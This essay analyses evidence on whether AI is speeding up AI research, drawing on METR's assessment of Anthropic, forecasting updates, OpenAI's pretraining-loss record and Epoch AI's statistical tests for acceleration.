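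The effort before 2026 is even harder to count. Many problems on such lists had years of attention from excellent mathematicians, and others had almost none. Part of the burst may come from AI giving neglected problems their first serious attempt, which can happen only once. Ranking problems by how often papers mention them reduces this effect, since often-mentioned problems are unlikely to have been neglected.

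The recorded dates of solutions are also unreliable. A website that tracks the problems of the mathematician Paul Erdős changed 111 of them from open to solved between the start of 2024 and August 2025, but Quanta Magazine (2026) notes that mathematicians had solved some of them years earlier. In those cases, the site's owner had only recently learned of the solution or checked the proof.

To get an exponent from mathematics, a researcher would need the cost of solving problems at several levels of difficulty, and a measure of difficulty that doesn't depend on who solved them. Laboratories could collect something like this by running old and new models on the same large set of problems and recording every failure. That would measure how quickly AI's mathematical ability grows with research effort. It would count as a system crossing because AI already proves theorems that the best people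 couldn't.

Mathematics is unusually well suited to AI improving past human level, because a computer can check a formal proof and a proof needs no laboratory. Some AI research can also be checked quickly, but many of its questions take a large training run to answer. The 65-fold jump is therefore closer to what would happen if experiments needed no time or compute than to a forecast for an AI laboratory.

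### Discovery rates outside mathematics

In August 2026, METR's Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush looked for similar jumps in many public records, treating January 2026 as when AI's effects might start to appear. The results differed sharply between fields. In software security, reported flaws in cURL, a widely used program for transferring data, rose from 9 in all of 2025 to 36 by late June 2026. Reported flaws in OpenSSL, which encrypts much of the internet's traffic, rose from 6 to 39 by early August.

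These counts have the same weakness as counts of theorems. On one measure, the number of reported flaws grew by 45% in the first half of 2026, while the number of flaws that attackers use grew by only 10%. METR adds that companies may have just spent a lot of money on looking. More searching through an old stock of flaws can raise the count for a while without making the next flaw any easier to find.

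METR judged that progress in mathematics had likely accelerated, but that the acceleration was hard to benchmark. Just under two problems a year were solved from Ben Green's list of 100 between 2019 and 2025, and AI helped solve two more in the first months of 2026. Solutions to problems on the Erdős list also rose in 2024, before AI had solved many problems, and METR can't explain that rise.

METR found no clear acceleration in optimisation, the field closest to AI research. It tracked seven records, including those for Stockfish and two contests to train a small AI model as fast as possible. In one contest, an AI system cut the record time for training an image classifier by about 23%, which was not unusual by past standards. In the other, which uses a language model, AI had made five credited contributions, which accounted for a small share of the total gain.

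The exponent in the best known bound on the speed of matrix multiplication, which describes how the work grows with the size of the matrices, fell from 2.81 in 1969 to 2.38 in 1990. The six improvements after 2010 lowered it by only 0.0024 in total. People made all six, so improvement in this field got much harder without any system or researcher passing human level.

METR called the lack of acceleration in optimisation "somewhat of a puzzle", because AI systems had beaten the record on several optimisation problems at trivial cost. One possible explanation is that laboratories keep their best methods secret, which is more likely in AI than in any other field. Anthropic also limits how much Claude Fable 5 will help outside users build frontier language models, so public contests may understate what the model can do inside the company.

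## What present automation shows

Public contests can't show how AI research goes inside a company. A small METR team studied this from inside Anthropic between 12 August and 29 October 2026. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic is probably improving its models about twice as fast as it used to, mostly because of AI.

The evidence comes from AI systems just below the researcher crossing, the point where the AI doing the improving becomes better overall than the best human researchers. Forecasters had already made predictions about this stretch, so the evidence tests how well they extrapolate.

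### Twice the old pace

METR interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and studied internal records of benchmark scores, computing power, staffing and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The records included scores for models Anthropic hadn't released.

Most of METR's team judged that by October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) notes that the team was not unanimous. METR would not have been surprised by a rate 1.3 times or three times the old one.

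The public part of the evidence is AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. In METR's main analysis, AECI scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before. The 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8 covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. METR's estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 under other assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed, most of which fitted the data about equally well.

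Adding other developers' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other developers do. Anthropic also had a period of fairly slow progress before late 2025, which would make a return to its normal pace look like acceleration.

METR is confident that the computing power used to train the models did not start growing faster. It thinks other factors unrelated to AI probably mattered a lot in late 2025, but guesses that AI now accounts for perhaps 80% of the speed-up. Anthropic's own staff had no consensus on that figure.

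Outsiders can't check most of this. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and it removed a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. The removed material includes METR's estimates of algorithmic progress, which an outsider would need to calculate r, the returns to research. Anthropic said it was protecting information that could speed up its competitors.

*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. A year is a short time in which to detect falling returns. In Forethought's simulation, a laboratory could hardly tell falling returns from constant ones after six doublings of software efficiency. If software efficiency used to triple every year and now grows three times as fast, it doubles fewer than five times in a year.

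### One jump or a steeper line

The public chart of AECI scores has few points and wide margins of error, so readers have fitted different lines to it. A single jump would raise A once without changing its growth rate, while a lasting rise in research effort would make the line steeper.

The candidate for a jump is Claude Mythos Preview, a large model that Anthropic's staff began using early in 2026. A comment on *over eight months of progress in two analyzing the mythos* quotes Anthropic's finding that the later Claude Opus 4.7 scored only about one point above the old trend of 13.6 points a year. If Mythos had already made research much faster, Opus 4.7 should probably have scored higher. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) accepts that a jump with no change in slope could explain the public models alone, but argues that it can't explain the unreleased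 ones.

In *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), a forum user redrew the chart with both a jump at Mythos and a change of slope. The later line rises 1.63 times as fast as the earlier one, or 1.69 times if the slope changes ten weeks after Mythos, to give researchers time to learn to use it. The user's best guess is that the pace has only recently reached twice the old rate and was closer to 1.5 times for much of 2026.

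Both slopes are well inside METR's range, so this reading differs from METR's more in how long the current pace has lasted than in the pace itself. Its weakness is that the chart has so few points that almost any extra bend would fit them.

A different objection concerns the cause. Another forum user, nostalgebraist, points out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a comment thread that began in 2024, that OpenAI's models also began improving about twice as fast in mid-to-late 2024. OpenAI introduced reasoning models at that time, trained with large amounts of reinforcement learning. Nobody credited that speedup to coding agents, which weren't good enough then. Anthropic's models sped up by about the same amount, but not until late 2025, perhaps because Anthropic adopted the same method later.

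This fits METR's view that other factors mattered in late 2025. It fits less well with METR's view that AI causes most of the speed-up today, but METR's reasons for that view are redacted. Hiring is another possible cause. Two of the eleven researchers METR quotes mentioned it, and one called it probably the biggest factor. But Anthropic was already hiring quickly before October 2025, so hiring could explain faster progress only if it sped up.

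### From a doubled pace to faster researchers

If AI has doubled the overall pace, it must have sped up researchers by much more. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) estimates by how much. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment and hasn't seen the redacted evidence.

The first step separates better methods from bigger training runs, which both add to effective compute. If training compute grows no faster than before, better methods have to provide the whole speed-up:

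speed-up in methods = 2 + (growth rate of training compute / old growth rate of A)

If methods and training compute used to grow equally fast, methods must now improve three times as fast as before. If methods grew twice as fast as training compute, they must improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra's central range is 2.5 to 3, which she widens to 2 to 3 because the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it are uncertain. The figure could also be about 3.4, based on estimates cited by Cunningham and colleagues that training compute grows four- to fivefold a year and pretraining methods improve threefold.

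The second step assumes that labour and chips for experiments have equal weight, so the pace of progress in methods rises with the square root of labour. A pace 2 to 3 times faster then implies a labour speed-up of 4 to 9 times. This result depends heavily on the weights. Thomas Kwa, also of METR, uses Greenblatt's newer weight of 0.45 on computing power, which would make the range 3.5 to 7.4 times. The weight of 0.67 from OpenAI's 2024 budget would make it 8 to 28 times.

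Cotra measures labour as speed, as if every researcher lived ten days for each calendar day. Faster researchers don't duplicate each other's work any more than slower ones do, so she doesn't need to discount for parallel work. Ten times as many researchers would achieve much less than the same researchers working ten times as fast, and Cotra doubts that any amount of hiring could have matched the effect of the speedup.

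The third step accounts for ideas getting harder to find. Growth in staff and chips was enough to offset this at the old pace of progress. At the new pace, researchers use up the easy ideas sooner, so AI's contribution has to keep growing to maintain that pace. Cotra therefore raises the estimate to about 10 times, but calls this figure very uncertain.

The research law shows how quickly the requirement grows. With equal weights and λ = 1,

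labour speed-up needed = m² × (A / A on the old trend)^(2/r)

where m is the speed-up in methods. The table assumes that A used to triple every year and that staff and chips keep growing as before.

| Speed-up in methods, m | Returns to research, r | At the start | After 3 months | After 6 months | After 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 4 | 7 | 12 | 36 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 7 | 12 |
| 3 | 1 | 9 | 27 | 81 | 729 |
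| 3 | 2 | 9 | 16 | 27 | 81 |

Cotra's figure of 10 matches the first row after about five months. If AI had been tripling the pace of methods since October 2025 with r at 1, it would now have to be making researchers over 700 times faster, which nobody believes. So AI can't have caused the whole speed-up all year unless r is well above 1. Otherwise, something else started the speed-up, or most of AI's effect is recent. METR's account of late 2025 and the forum user's guess about 2026 both make the problem smaller.

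### Do researchers work ten times faster?

Cotra notes that the estimate agrees with what Anthropic's staff report. In informal Slack polls, employees said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treats the polls as very loose evidence. Kwa cites an earlier METR trial in which programmers thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower. Those programmers had less experience with AI and much weaker tools.

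Kwa's own estimate starts from code output. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers each merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in earlier years. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. If researchers used to spend half their time coding and AI helps with nothing else, Kwa's formula gives a labour speed-up of √8, or about 2.8.

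That figure hardly depends on how well code can substitute for other work, staying between 2.75 and 3.07 across a wide range of assumptions. If code is a poor substitute, AI must have made coding far faster to produce eight times as much of it, and researchers gain by moving their time to other work. If code is a good substitute, a smaller gain in coding speed explains the same output. The figure falls to about 2 if AI writes almost twice as many lines for the same job and helps less with the most important code.

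By this method, researchers were two to three times faster in the spring. To reach Cotra's tenfold figure by October, they would have had to become another three to five times faster in about five months. AI could have produced this increase by helping with much more than code. But a tenfold gain leaves people only a tenth of the old working time for everything AI doesn't do. That is a strong claim about a laboratory where people still choose the research direction. In April, Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* had described even a fourfold gain as very unlikely.

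### Davidson's three links

Faster researchers bring full automation closer, but their speed doesn't show that progress will accelerate by itself afterwards. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, treats these as separate questions. The evidence moved him strongly towards earlier dates for full automation. On whether progress would then accelerate by itself, he divides the feedback loop into three links and considers how much evidence the assessment provides about each.

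The first link, from capability to labour, is how much useful research labour a higher ECI score provides. Davidson now thinks this link is much stronger than he used to. Labour rose a great deal while scores rose only about as much as in two years of progress at the old rate, and he would have expected that much extra labour to require a much larger rise in scores.

The second link is from labour to total research effort, which also depends on chips. Davidson changed his view of this link only slightly. A doubled pace counts against the extreme view that extra labour barely helps without faster growth in computing power. It doesn't test the more moderate view that chips will cap the speed-up at several times today's pace.

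Take the earlier example of an elasticity of substitution of 0.67, which limits the speed-up in methods to four times, and compare it with Cotra's formula, which has no limit:

| Speed-up in methods | Labour speed-up needed, no limit | Labour speed-up needed, limit of four times |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 6 |
| 3 | 9 | 42 |
| 4 | 16 | impossible |

At twice the old pace, the two views imply similar labour gains, and no poll of employees could distinguish a gain of 4 from a gain of 6. A laboratory could therefore be approaching a bottleneck without seeing one at the present pace. If methods are already improving three times as fast as before, the limit would be close and the labour gain would have to be far larger than anyone reports.

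The assessment also doesn't directly test Davidson's other worry, that some methods work only at larger training scales, because Anthropic's training compute grew throughout the period.

The third link is from total effort to capability. Davidson became a bit more optimistic about it because some of the speed-up in late 2025 seems to have come from progress getting easier. This link is the closest to r, and it trades off against the first, since someone who doubts that AI made researchers much faster has to explain the doubled pace another way, usually by supposing that each unit of effort achieved more.

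This inference could fail if, as Davidson mentions, inputs other than AI also grew faster, such as hiring or the chips available for experiments. METR's confidence concerns training compute, not compute for experiments. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety work and improving capabilities. So outsiders can't tell whether the supply of chips for capability research rose unusually quickly.

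Davidson concludes that the evidence favours acceleration but "could still go either way". That seems right, because the strongest evidence is about the first link, and a strong first link can't make up for a hard limit at the second.

### Fifteen per cent a point

Two months before METR's assessment, Cunningham and colleagues tried to estimate the strength of the whole loop, φ × r, which has to exceed 1 for progress to accelerate by itself. They split φ into two steps, from software efficiency to capability and from capability to research effort.

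They set the returns to research, r, at 1 because software efficiency and the main research inputs had both been roughly tripling every year. They set the elasticity of the first step at 6.5, so each doubling of A adds about 4.5 points to the ECI. With r at 1, research effort has to double each time A doubles, so it must grow at a continuous rate of about 15% per ECI point.

They estimated from reports of how much AI helps engineers that the actual gain since the launch of coding agents had been about 9% per point. At that rate, doubling A raises research effort by only about 50%, and φ × r is about 0.6. They concluded that the loop was not yet strong enough to sustain acceleration, but that the gain per point had been rising.

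The threshold depends on r. It would be about 10% per point if r were 1.5, and the estimated 9% would meet it if r were 1.7. Cunningham and colleagues cite one estimate that methods across the whole of training improve tenfold a year, not threefold, which would put r at about 2.1 and the threshold near 7%. But with an elasticity of 6.5, tenfold growth in methods plus the usual growth in training compute would have raised the index by about 25 points a year. Anthropic's version rose by about 14 a year before the break, much closer to the 17 that threefold growth gives.

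METR's assessment provides new figures for the other side of the comparison. AECI has recently risen by about 29 points a year, assuming its points are worth about the same as the public index's. The table combines that pace with the available estimates of researchers' speed. The fourfold figure comes from a survey Anthropic ran in March.

| Change in labour speed | Period | AECI points | Gain in labour per point | Gain in effort per point, if chips have half the weight |
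|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 12 times | October 2025 to October 2026 | 29 | 9% | 4% |
| 4 to 12 times | March to October 2026 | 17 | 6% | 3% |
| 2.8 to 12 times | Spring to October 2026 | 12 | 12% | 6% |

None of these reaches 15%, even if labour counts as all of research effort, so the polls don't overturn the September conclusion. Much of the rise in the gain in the last row could come from the change of method, because that row compares Kwa's estimate from code with a Slack poll.

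The doubled pace is harder to reconcile with the September figures. A 12-fold gain in labour could sustain a doubled pace of methods for six months if r is 1, but for a full year only if r is about 2 (see the earlier table). A higher r would lower the threshold to about 8%. The loop would still fall short of that threshold if chips have half the weight, because effort would rise by at most 6% per point.

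The pace of progress can double even if the feedback loop from AI to AI research is too weak to sustain acceleration, because staff and chips also grew throughout the year. That growth was already offsetting the rising difficulty of research, so AI's help could raise the pace. If staff and chips were fixed, AI would have to offset that difficulty alone before the pace could rise.

### A forecast that failed in three months

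The AI Futures Project, whose model is described in the section on differences among people, had published new forecasts less than three months before METR's assessment and then had to revise them. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) estimate that AI alone has made progress 1.7 times as fast, a gain about 80% as large as the 90% METR measured. In August, even Daniel Kokotajlo, who made the group's most aggressive forecast, had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November 2026 at less than 4%.

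Other forecasts had the same error. Mowshowitz reports that Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. *AI 2027*, which many readers had considered too fast, was about five months too slow on this measure.

Using several methods, the group now expects a superhuman AI researcher to arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. They define this as AI that a company would rather rely on alone than on the best human team without AI. Kokotajlo had previously given it only even odds of arriving before 2029.

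| Method | Forecast date |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth in research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extend employees' reports of their own speed | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI does | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growing gain in research speed per ECI point | July or December 2027 |
| Keep only the old model's runs that match a 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |

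The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because most of the methods use the same year of data from the same company. The last method has a further problem, because it keeps only runs that were unlikely under the old model. This is sensible if the model had the right structure and only its settings were wrong, but if the structure was wrong, the surviving runs match the present for the wrong reasons. When the group also required a speed-up of 1.2 times in May 2026, the forecast moved later.

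Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of such a researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50% and warns that small changes in the rate of acceleration move the date a lot.

The fourth method relies on Lifland and colleagues' view that each ECI point now multiplies research speed by more than the previous one did, which matters more for the returns to research than any of the dates. If AI wasn't speeding up progress at all in October 2025, their speed-up figure of 1.2 for May 2026 would mean a gain of about 1% per point. The rise from 1.2 to their figure of 1.7 for November would be about 2.4% per point. An exponent fitted to the first period would badly underestimate the speed-up in the second.

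### Why the forecast failed

The simplest explanation is that forecasters had the wrong starting point. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, the private version of the same report put the central estimate just below two, and METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of its leading indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that models Anthropic had by 15 July had crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research.

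If so, the speed-up that forecasters in August considered nearly impossible for November had perhaps almost been reached already. They lacked information about the present, which probably explains much of the miss, so their mistake is weak evidence about whether their exponents were right. The missing information can't easily explain the growing gain per point, unless the earlier speed-ups were also larger than anyone outside knew.

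Automating the last human steps could explain that growth. Suppose AI takes over another 15% of the original research work with each fixed rise in its score and does its share almost instantly, while people do the rest at their old speed.

| Share of work that people still do | Labour speed | Gain from the last step |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.0 | – |
| 85% | 1.2 | 18% |
| 70% | 1.4 | 21% |
| 55% | 1.8 | 27% |
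| 40% | 2.5 | 38% |
| 25% | 4.0 | 60% |
| 10% | 10 | 150% |

Each step produces a larger gain than the last, although AI takes over the same amount of work each time. The difficulty of research, β, stays constant, but φ changes because AI becomes more useful as people become a smaller part of the process.

This mechanism fits what employees told METR. One said that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now try far more. METR also found that AI couldn't yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training, though researchers described "signs of life". A laboratory in that position would be near the bottom of the table, where small gains in automation have large effects.

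The gain per point can't keep growing this way once people leave the process, because there would be no human delay left to remove. Further gains would have to come from more capable AI or more copies of it, and chips would limit both. It is therefore reasonable to project the growing gain up to full automation, but projecting it further assumes that another source of gains will replace this one at the same rate. The growth could also end sooner, as a temporary spurt, if AI can't take over the last few tasks.

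The third explanation is a regime change, meaning a lasting change in an exponent. Anthropic's adoption of large-scale reinforcement learning could have been one, since OpenAI's line stayed steep after its own break in 2024. If so, the exponent changed because researchers found a new method, while the systems were still below human level on much of their work. An estimate of r from before the break would then have been wrong afterwards for reasons unrelated to human level.

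A wrong starting estimate and the automation of human work together explain most of the public evidence without any change in β, but it can't rule one out. Easier research and more useful AI would both steepen the AECI line. Telling them apart would require the growth rates of Anthropic's software efficiency and research inputs, which the company has not published.

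## How to recognise a change in the curve early

Even a laboratory with good records of its own software efficiency and research inputs could miss a change in the difficulty exponent, β, for a long time. Suppose AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, with λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5, and β rises to 0.8 after software efficiency, A, has doubled five times. If one unit of time is how long a doubling would take at the starting growth rate, the first ten doublings take 9.3 units, compared with 7.2 if β had stayed at 0.5.

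| Doubling of A | Time if β stays at 0.5 | Time if β rises to 0.8 | Extra time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.73 | 0.73 | – |
| 6 | 0.68 | 0.76 | 11% |
| 7 | 0.64 | 0.87 | 37% |
| 8 | 0.59 | 1.00 | 68% |
| 10 | 0.52 | 1.32 | 155% |

The first doubling after the break takes only 11% longer than it would have on the old curve. When the old curve would have finished that doubling, A is about 6% lower than expected. To see the difference straight away, the laboratory would have to know its doubling time to within about 5%. Outsiders' estimates of the doubling time for language models range from five to 14 months.

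With a typical error of 25% on each doubling time, the break would stand out at about the third doubling after it. Those three doublings take 2.6 units. If a unit is eight months, roughly the pace from 2012 to 2023, the laboratory would need about 21 months to be fairly sure that progress had got harder, even if it knew the old curve exactly.

A change in the other direction gives less warning. If β falls from 0.5 to 0.2 at the same point, the next doubling takes 10% less time than expected, and the first three doublings take 1.4 units in total, or about a year.

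A break in the curve shows up sooner in research effort than in calendar time. By the end of the first doubling after β rises to 0.8, keeping up with the old curve would take 41% more effort than the old exponents imply. A laboratory would notice this only if it put in the extra effort and counted all of it, including AI labour, which a headcount leaves out. dprkay, the forum user who redrew the Anthropic chart, reads a chart from OpenAI as showing that its heavy AI users (researchers at the 90th percentile) doubled their spending on AI in five weeks last summer, to $7,500 a day.

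In this example, both curves have the same growth rate at the break and separate only as A rises. A jump in the growth rate within a few months therefore suggests a cause other than β, such as a burst of research effort, a much larger training run or a new way of measuring progress.

### OpenAI's loss record

The most striking recent bend was sudden. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), published on 22 November 2026 by OpenAI's chief scientist, reports the log-perplexity of the company's base models back to GPT-3.5. Pachocki argues that developers need a shared measure of progress so urgently that it is worth giving competitors a clearer view of OpenAI's position.

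Researchers calculate log-perplexity by taking the negative natural logarithm of the probability that a model gave to each next piece of text, then averaging the results (Raschka 2026, *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*). OpenAI tested every model on the same sample of its own code, which it had kept out of training.

METR's *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two straight lines to the record. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. The probability that models typically gave the correct next token therefore rose by about 2% a year before the break and 17% a year after it.

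The ratio of 7.1 is less certain than the break itself. METR now gives a range of four to ten, depending on how one fits the trend, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report. The earlier line is nearly flat, falling only about 0.07 in more than three years, so a small error in it changes the ratio a lot.

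Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, mentions one possible error. OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the program that cuts text into the pieces a model predicts, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and may not have corrected for the change. The new tokenizer has a larger vocabulary, so its pieces tend to be longer and harder to predict. If the change hid a further fall of 0.07, the earlier slope would double and the ratio would drop to about 3.5. The change came too early to have caused the steep fall in 2026.

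Mowshowitz also reports that Toby Ord suspects the whole shape of the curve is an artefact of the measurement. Mowshowitz doubts it, but OpenAI admits that its sample of text is small, and the sample is all code. Raschka expects some future gains in pretraining to come from choices such as how much code to include in the training data. A laboratory that included more code would lower its loss on this test faster than on other text.

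### Why the fall became steeper

OpenAI's researchers may have had much more help from AI in 2026, which would count as a rise in research effort. Two other explanations involve no change in the pace of research. OpenAI may have put several years of delayed work into its models at once, or it may have caught up on the size of its training runs.

gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, makes the case for the last two together. OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman described a model known as Spud, from about March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at the same time. Outsiders also widely believe that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years before that. gw estimates that five or six months separated Spud from the base model behind GPT-6.2, which leaves time for one or more larger runs. The post calls this account "the null hypothesis to beat" and criticises METR for leaving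 it out.

The size of the break supports gw's view. Over a short range, each tenfold rise in effective compute lowers the loss by roughly the same amount. If OpenAI's base models had been gaining effective compute at the industry's usual pace of about tenfold a year, growth seven times as fast would mean a ten-million-fold gain each year. That is implausible, so the earlier pace must have been unusually slow.

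OpenAI's models support the same conclusion. Mowshowitz notes that the loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. GPT-4.5, an unusually large model from early 2025, had already reached about the same loss as the later GPT-5.5. Part of the steep fall therefore only returned OpenAI to a loss it had already reached with a larger model. The losses below that level, including those of GPT-6.2 and an unreleased model, are new.

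The timing also makes it unlikely that AI started the break. dprkay guesses that a better pretraining method takes three to six months to appear in a finished model, so AI would have had to speed up OpenAI's research a great deal by the autumn of 2025. METR thinks that causes other than AI probably still mattered a lot at Anthropic at that time. AI could more easily have helped keep the loss falling through the rest of 2026.

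According to *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026), Pachocki expects more from AI later and thinks it could help bring a burst of breakthroughs in training methods as early as 2027.

The three explanations predict different things.

| Explanation | Loss over the next year or two | Loss plotted against training computation | When researchers found the new methods |
|---|---|---|---|
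| AI-assisted research | Keeps falling at about 0.156 a year, or faster | Falls further and further below the old curve | Mostly since late 2025 |
| Delayed research landing at once | Slows towards about 0.06 a year | Drops below the old curve once | Mostly in 2024 and 2025 |
| Catching up on scale | Slows once the training runs stop growing unusually fast | Stays on the old curve | Makes no difference |

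The figure of 0.06 is the average yearly fall in the loss over the period when the research took place. The loss fell by about 0.04 in the two years before February 2026 and by about 0.12 in the nine months afterwards, a total of 0.16 in two and three-quarter years. If research carried on at a steady pace throughout and only its use was delayed, the loss should return to falling by roughly 0.06 a year when the backlog runs out.

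*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) describes how such a backlog could build up again. Pachocki has proposed that developers agree not to go below a certain loss until they can understand and monitor their models better. Larsen and colleagues support such a limit but warn that companies would keep discovering methods they couldn't use. If a company later broke the agreement, it could quickly return to near the old trend. The loss curve would then show a flat stretch followed by a sudden steep fall, even if research had been equally hard throughout.

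### Two measures that disagree

Anthropic published its own loss curve on 4 December 2026. If help from AI had caused most of the break in OpenAI's curve, Anthropic's should show a break of similar size, since METR found that AI had roughly doubled the pace of progress at Anthropic. Techkoll reports METR's view that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, though the change is less clear than in OpenAI's. This may be partly because Anthropic's loss was already falling before 2026, while OpenAI's was fairly flat.

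The two companies used different text, so their slopes aren't directly comparable. The most likely explanation is that most of OpenAI's sevenfold ratio is recovery from a slow period, and the rest is a smaller acceleration that both companies share.

Loss also misses a large part of what makes models capable. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, calls it an excellent research tool, useful for predicting how strong a model will be after pretraining. But it doesn't reflect the effects of reinforcement learning, the second stage of training. Lorica gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-4o and its reasoning model o3, which have about the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. At the 14 points a year that Anthropic's models used to gain, that difference is about a year and a half of progress that loss doesn't show.

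In 2026 the disagreement went the other way. Techkoll reports that OpenAI's loss bent sharply but that neither the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) nor METR's own capability index has a matching break. In a note on 5 December, three METR researchers suggested that this is because models differ in how well they use extra text, such as a long chain of reasoning written before the answer. A model that uses it well can score higher on benchmarks without predicting text any better. Capability would then depend on both skills, and the balance between them has varied over time in OpenAI's models.

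METR presents this as a hypothesis in a note, and its notes get less review than its reports. If it is right, a forecaster who followed only loss would have missed the gains from reasoning models in 2024, and one who followed only ECI would have missed the change in pretraining in 2026. Either forecaster could mistake a shift from one skill to the other for a change in the difficulty of research.

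### Epoch AI's test for acceleration

Fitting a line by eye is a poor way to find a break, because a curve with more bends always fits past data better. Epoch AI used a stricter test in *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026). It fitted eight curves, including a straight line, a line with one break and a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date, to the data up to a certain date and checked how well each predicted the next six months. It then added one more AI model to the data and repeated the process.

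Progress had clearly sped up on three of the test's four measures of capability: ECI, METR's time horizon on a logarithmic scale, and an index that Epoch AI built from several mathematics benchmarks. A pair of straight lines described the data best, one for ordinary models and one for reasoning models. Reasoning models jumped ahead once and then improved two to three times as fast as ordinary models.

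The fourth index came from WeirdML V2, a benchmark in which models write code for unusual machine-learning problems. A single straight line predicted its scores best. Epoch AI suggests that reinforcement learning may not have prepared models for the benchmark's conditions, which allow only five attempts and no outside tools. The data also covered only about a year before reasoning models, so the test had little power to find a break and could have missed a moderate one, as in the worked example.

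Several other accelerating curves predicted the first three measures almost as well, so Epoch AI couldn't determine the growth rate precisely. This matters for forecasts because a new training method could change the slope once without any further acceleration, while a curve that keeps bending upwards would suggest that a feedback loop is gaining strength. The data up to April 2026 fitted both patterns.

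The date and size of a break are also uncertain, because they depend on the measure used. Epoch AI's *ai capabilities progress has sped up* estimates that progress accelerated by 90% on ECI, starting in April 2024, and by 40% on METR's time horizon, starting in October 2024. Both accelerations probably reflect the arrival of reasoning models.

The release schedule can distort such comparisons too. If companies release models more often, a chart of record scores tends to look as if progress has sped up. Epoch AI prepared its data in four ways, partly to guard against this, and reached the same broad conclusions each time.

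Time horizons can also make steady improvement look like a slowdown. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) analyses the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and finds that, between about 2 and 30 minutes of human working time, longer tasks are hardly more difficult for AI. Outside that range, difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. A model series that improved at a constant rate would move quickly through the easy range and then seem to slow down, just as it would if improvement were getting harder.

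### What each kind of curve would show

Several measures together might identify a change in β, but no single one can. The first row below uses λ = 0.6, with β at 0.5 for the smooth curve, 0.8 for the harder regime and 0.2 for the easier one.

| Sign | Smooth curve | Harder regime | Easier regime | What could imitate a change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra effort needed to keep the same pace after each doubling of A | 78% | 152% | 26% | AI labour or outside ideas that nobody counts |
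| Gain in research effort per ECI point | Steady | Shrinks | Grows | AI taking over the last human steps |
| Saving from new methods at fixed computing power, for the same growth in effort | About the same factor each year | Shrinks, even if results on larger runs hold up | Grows without more chips | Guesswork about how older methods would perform at larger scale |
| Spread across tasks | Hard-to-check tasks trail by a steady margin | Gap widens, and gains slow where models have passed the best people | Gains reach tasks that nobody trained the models for | Heavier training on tasks that a computer can check |

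The most direct sign is a change in the effort needed for each gain, because that is how β is defined. The gain per ECI point reflects φ, the exponent from software efficiency to research effort, so it can change while β stays the same. It will also be hard to interpret until people leave the research process, because automating the last human steps temporarily raises the gain per point. If the gain per point kept growing after that, it would be much stronger evidence that improvement is easier for more capable AI.

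Models' progress already differs between kinds of task. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements with longer and more open-ended tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report in MIT Technology Review, models kept improving exponentially on some capabilities but were weaker on tasks that needed judgement. METR's staff asked models to design new AI evaluations and found none of the results useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

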